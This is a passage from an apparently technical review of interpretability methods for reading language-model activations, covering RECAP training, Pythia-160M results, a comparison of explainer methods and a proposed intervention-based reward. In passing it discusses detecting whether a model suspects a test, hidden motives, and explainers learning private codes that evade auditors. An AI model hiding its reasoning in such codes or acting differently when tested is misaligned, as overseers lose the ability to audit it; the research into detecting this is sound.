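The facts have to come from outside the model. Dingeto also trained the target to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions. This removed information that a probe could previously read, because the target can easily match the reconstructions by discarding whatever they miss. Next-token prediction got no worse, so the usual measure of performance did not detect this.

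In the invented stories, RECAP made the chosen details fully readable to new probes. It raised the prediction loss by 0.001 nats per token, which corresponds to about 0.1% less probability for each correct token. New NLAs trained on these activations stated the chosen details correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

The results were more mixed on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. Dingeto trained this model further with heads that predicted which of 64 chosen words had appeared in the recent text.

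| Measure | Ordinary training | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of a new probe for the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words stated by a new verbalizer that are correct | 6% | 44–46% |
| Chosen words present in the text that the verbalizer states | 7% | 29% |

Prediction loss rose by 0.010 nats, or about 1% less probability per correct token, which was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats. Most of the 512 words are absent from any given passage, so the heads first learned to answer "absent" every time. This gave them a low loss but made nothing readable. Giving present and absent words equal weight in the heads' loss fixed the problem.

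RECAP makes information available to a probe more reliably than it makes the verbalizer truthful. More than half of the words the verbalizer stated were still wrong, while a probe reading the same activations was right about 80% of the time at the same rate of recovery. False wording that the reconstructor relied on became only slightly less common. Larger reconstructors and a direct reward for truth didn't close the gap, but an auditor could use the probe to check the verbalizer's claims. The probe ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP.

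RECAP covers only facts that someone has chosen and can label. Words outside the chosen set became no easier to read. Developers would also have to keep the heads in place, at least intermittently, because without them the information fades within a few hundred steps of further training. To detect whether the model suspects a test, developers would need reliable labels for that suspicion, and with those labels an ordinary probe might be enough. Even then, RECAP would show that the activation stores the fact, not that the model uses it.

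### A reward for claims about reasoning

The repairs tie their outputs to different things, which limits what kind of claim each can support.

| Method | What it ties the output to | Kind of claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction matching | The target model's behaviour | None directly, because the output is an edit and not text |
| Flow-NLA | The activation | What the activation encodes, if the words keep their ordinary meaning |
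| AVPO | The source text | What the text mentions |
| RECAP | Facts chosen in advance | Whether the activation encodes those facts |

Claims about a model's reasoning need to be tested by intervening on the model and observing its behaviour, because two different methods often produce the same ordinary output. Šekrst and Geld propose that if a claim about what a state does were false, something observable should fail. The claim that the model adds 4 + 4 + 4 meets this condition, because if it is true, changing the running total from 8 to 9 will change the answer from 12 to 13.

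Some explainers are already trained on behaviour in a limited way. Li and colleagues come closest, since their explainers learn from the measured results of swapping activations. Their training examples are evenly divided between swaps that change the output and swaps that don't, so an explainer can't score well by always giving the same answer. But the explainer only predicts the result of a specified swap and doesn't describe the computation in free-form text.

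*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) compresses activations into a small set of active concepts, from which a second model predicts the text that follows. In the main version, that text comes from web pages, so it isn't the target model's behaviour. Training on the target's own predictions gave similar but slightly worse results. Both versions reward a list of concepts rather than sentences.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make the rules a model states agree with its behaviour, so it concerns a model's account of itself rather than a reading of its activations. It also shows how a behavioural reward can go wrong. When training changed the behaviour to fit the rules, the model became more conventional, and an outside predictor that never saw the rules improved from 73.0% to 78.5%. Agreement increased, but the rules added little to what the predictor could work out without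 them.

None of these systems writes open-ended text about an activation and earns its reward from the target model's response to an intervention. One could build such a reward by giving a separate language model a description $I$ of an intervention and asking it to predict the output, with and without the explanation $z$. If $y'$ is the output that researchers then measure, the reward could be

$$r = \ln q(y'\mid z,I) - \ln q(y'\mid I),$$

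where $q$ is the probability that the reader assigns to it. Suppose the answer does change to 13 after the edit to the running total. If the explanation raises the reader's probability for 13 from 10% to 60%, the reward is $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$. An explanation that the model recalls the product would lead the reader to expect 12 and would earn a negative reward. Subtracting the second term withholds credit for what the reader could predict anyway, which matters because Karvonen and colleagues found that transcripts alone predicted the effects of edits as well as transcripts combined with activation tools. The reader would also have to stay frozen, since a reader that trained together with the explainer could learn a private code.

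This design is untested, and researchers would have to locate the running total before they could edit it. For a hidden motive, they would need a way to remove it without disturbing everything else the model represents.
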